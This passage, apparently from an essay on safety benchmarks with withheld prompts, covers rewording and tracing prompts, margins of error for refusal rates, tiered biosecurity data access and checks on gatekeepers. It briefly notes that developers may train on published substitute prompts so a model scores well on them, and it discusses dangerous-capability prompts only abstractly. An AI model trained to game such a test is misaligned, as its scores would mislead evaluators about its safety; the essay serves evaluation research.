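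On average, the new questions shared about 4% of their three-word sequences with the originals. That makes a search for exact phrases nearly useless, but someone using an AI search tool could look for the same situation described in other words. The team also changed the test by deleting greetings to other forum members and adding context that had been obvious on the original forum, so that the questions would resemble ones people might ask a chatbot. This probably made HelpBench more realistic, but researchers can't use a score on the reworded questions to confirm a score on the originals.

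Rewording is riskier for self-harm prompts, where a small change can make someone seem much more or less likely to act. Tan and colleagues used AI models to rewrite about 6,500 prompts for settings such as a counselling chat or a search box, telling the models to preserve the facts and the level of risk. They tried 22 set-ups and used an automatic judge to reject any that changed the severity in more than 5% of cases. Only three models passed all the checks. But two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 270 rewrites and found that about 10% had changed the severity, so the automatic judge probably missed some failures. At that rate, about six of 60 rewritten forum posts would be noticeably more or less serious than the originals.

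The same review put "leakage" at 1.2%, counting rewrites that still show traces of the website they came from or of the rewriting itself. This figure offers limited reassurance about privacy because it doesn't measure whether anyone could find the original post. The benchmark's other prompts, nearly 4,000 forum posts, keep their original wording apart from anonymisation, so they are easier to trace if the source is still online.

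In *Spinning words as disguise*, Reagle and Gaur (2022) tested whether people could trace reworded posts, after Reagle had found the originals of about 39% of the messages that other researchers had reworded. They put ten quotations from Reddit posts labelled as fiction through two commercial tools that spammers use to disguise copied articles. Google found the source of three of the 20 machine rewordings and seven of 54 rewordings by human volunteers, a similar rate.

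The tools mostly swapped single words, sometimes badly: one changed "for a reason" to "for a factor". Reagle and Gaur recommend replacing unusual words, rearranging sentences and then testing every disguise with a search engine, because even a thorough rewording can fail. Tests today should include AI search tools, which are much better at matching meaning than Google was in 2021.

For the 40 dangerous-capability prompts, the publisher could write questions on closely related but harmless topics, as the WMDP team did. Rewording alone wouldn't help if the procedure that a prompt describes is itself dangerous.

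### Comparing substitutes with the originals

A publisher can check how good its substitute prompts are by running the same models on the substitutes and the originals. Suppose it writes one substitute for each of the 120 hidden prompts and tests the two models from the earlier example, plus a third that refuses 90% of the originals.

| Model | Originals refused | Substitutes refused | Pairs where the result changed |
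|---|---|---|---|
| First | 84 (70.0%) | 90 (75.0%) | 22 |
| Second | 103 (85.8%) | 108 (90.0%) | 15 |
| Third | 108 (90.0%) | 109 (90.8%) | 11 |

The models rank in the same order on both sets, and the first is clearly the weakest, so the substitutes would probably identify another weak model. The substitutes are less useful for separating the second and third models, which are only one prompt apart. The last column shows changes that don't appear in the totals, since a model could refuse 108 prompts in each set but fail on completely different ones.

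Some of these changes would happen without any rewording, because a model's replies to the same prompt can vary. The publisher should therefore run the original prompts twice. If the first model's results changed on ten prompts between those two runs, the rewording would probably explain only about half of its 22 changes.

Even good substitutes leave a good deal of uncertainty when there are so few of them. For a refusal rate p measured on n unrelated prompts, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

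1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a 90% refusal rate on 120 prompts, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. The third model's true refusal rate on prompts of this kind could be anywhere from about 85% to 95%, so nobody can confidently say it is safer than the second. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 3,460 prompts. With AILuminate's 12,000, it would be about half a point.

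This margin applies when someone uses the score to predict how the model will treat other prompts, including the substitutes, but not when they only want to confirm that it refused 108 of these particular 120 prompts. The first model's refusal rate was 5 percentage points higher on the substitutes than on the originals, with a margin of about 7.6 points. The refusal rate on other prompts written like the substitutes could therefore be from about 3 points lower to about 13 points higher than on the originals.

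Writing several versions of each substitute helps less than writing the same number of unrelated prompts, because a model that mishandles one version of a scenario is likely to mishandle others. BioDisclose has 480 prompts but only 24 scenarios. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave detailed answers 12.5 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the prompts had been unrelated, the margin of error would have been about 6 points, and the difference would have been clear. Zhu and colleagues accounted for the overlap between prompts that share a scenario and got a range of 0.4 to 24 points. After also correcting for comparing ten pairs of models, they couldn't rule out that the difference was due to chance.

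A comparison like this can also go out of date. Once the substitutes are public, a developer may train on them, and its next model could do well on the substitutes but badly on the originals. The publisher would need to keep testing new models on both.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Some prompts need more protection than others, and a publisher might grade them in the way Bloomfield and colleagues propose for new pathogen data. They suggest five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much the data could help an AI model predict or design dangerous viruses.

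| Level | Kind of data | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Everyone |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users under managed access |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species or escape detection | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Users with an approved project |
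| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Users who pass advance screening |

Each level adds technical controls such as activity logs, and levels 3 and 4 require a secure research environment. The tiered system spares most researchers from having to apply for anything. FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, criticised a draft NIH policy for treating all data alike, whatever the privacy risk.

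A benchmark publisher could do something similar with the 40 dangerous-capability prompts. It could show the one-line requests to any registered researcher and keep prompts that contain part of a procedure in a secure environment. It shouldn't publish each prompt's level, since that would show an attacker which prompts to look for.

The five levels are partly guesswork. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that data on what a virus's genes do is more dangerous than the genetic sequence itself, but they note that some models can already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will thrive. Their proposal also covers only new data, so it would not restrict text that is already public, such as the older copy of the 40 prompts.

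### The COVID-19 objection

People can die if access controls delay urgent research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the proposal to the start of the pandemic. Scientists shared the virus's genome openly on 10 January 2020, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how the virus binds to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using this work to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Under the proposal, much of the data could have fallen into level 3 or 4.

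Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. The objection is that this exception is hardest to apply in the first weeks, when nobody knows how serious the outbreak will be and the experts who must decide may not have met yet.

They also propose general safeguards against delay. Researchers would get a guaranteed timeline for decisions and could appeal to a neutral body. An independent board would write rules clear enough to leave little room for local opinion. These measures would help in normal times, but even a two-week guarantee would have been slow in January 2020. It might be better to lift the restrictions automatically for any newly discovered human virus and let the board reimpose them later, although nobody can take back data that others have already downloaded.

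Checking a benchmark is rarely so urgent, but it would be if a popular new chatbot seemed to be encouraging users to harm themselves. The publisher could then run the 60 forum posts through the chatbot the same day and report the result, without waiting to approve anyone's access.

### Gatekeepers who delay or refuse

Whoever controls access can misuse that power. A publisher might approve its friends in a week, leave a critic waiting for months or refuse without giving a reason. The NIH's experience suggests these worries are realistic. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, its committees can take months to consider requests for genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seemed arbitrary or meant to block unpopular research. Appealing is difficult or impossible. The people complaining have an interest in getting access, and some of the refusals may have been justified,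 but outsiders can't tell if the decisions aren't explained.

Publishers tend to ask for a university affiliation because it is easy to check, but this puts independent researchers at a disadvantage, even if nobody intends it. One of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed said that some scientists may be afraid to identify themselves in case their research interests lead to funding cuts or intimidation. Carter and Butchello suggest looser checks for people who use a tool through a controlled interface than for those who download it. A benchmark publisher could likewise run tests for anyone who asks and require proof of identity only from people who want to read the prompts.

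An independent reviewer would deal with the worst conflict of interest, which is that the publisher decides whether critics can see the prompts its own model failed. If the publisher refuses a critic's request, the reviewer can read the prompts and decide whether the refusal was reasonable. This works only if the publisher has agreed in advance to accept the decision and can't dismiss the reviewer for it.

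A deadline prevents a publisher from refusing a request by not answering it. For example, a request still undecided after 30 days could go to the reviewer automatically. Granting it automatically would be simpler, but too risky for prompts that contain part of a weapons procedure.

Publishing refusals would make favouritism easier to see. Once a year, the publisher could list how many requests it had refused and why, without naming the applicants. If it had approved 18 of 20 requests from AI companies but only five of 20 from independent researchers, it would need to explain the difference. Three requests a year are too few to show such a pattern, so the reviewer matters more for benchmarks that receive so few.

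All three measures depend on the publisher's cooperation. Conferences and journals can encourage it by requiring a working access procedure for publication, as NeurIPS now does for restricted datasets.

### When the publisher has vanished

Sometimes nobody is left to ask, because students graduate, companies close and email addresses stop working. Microsoft planned for this by giving IBBIS an endowment to keep its access programme running, and by arranging for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. The agreement also allows the material to become public once the risk has faded. A small research group can't afford an endowment, but it can leave a sealed copy with its university's data archive, along with written instructions on who may see it.

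If the publisher made no such plan, a researcher can ask its former colleagues, university and funder, and the journal that reviewed the paper. One of them may have a copy and the authority to share it. If none of them does, the 20 withheld items are probably permanently lost, and nobody can fully confirm the publisher's figures for the hidden prompts.

Other researchers could still use the 880 public prompts and write new ones from the publisher's description of the missing groups. Testing the original models on 120 new prompts could reveal a large error in the published results, but it couldn't settle a dispute over a few percentage points. The original models may also no longer be available.
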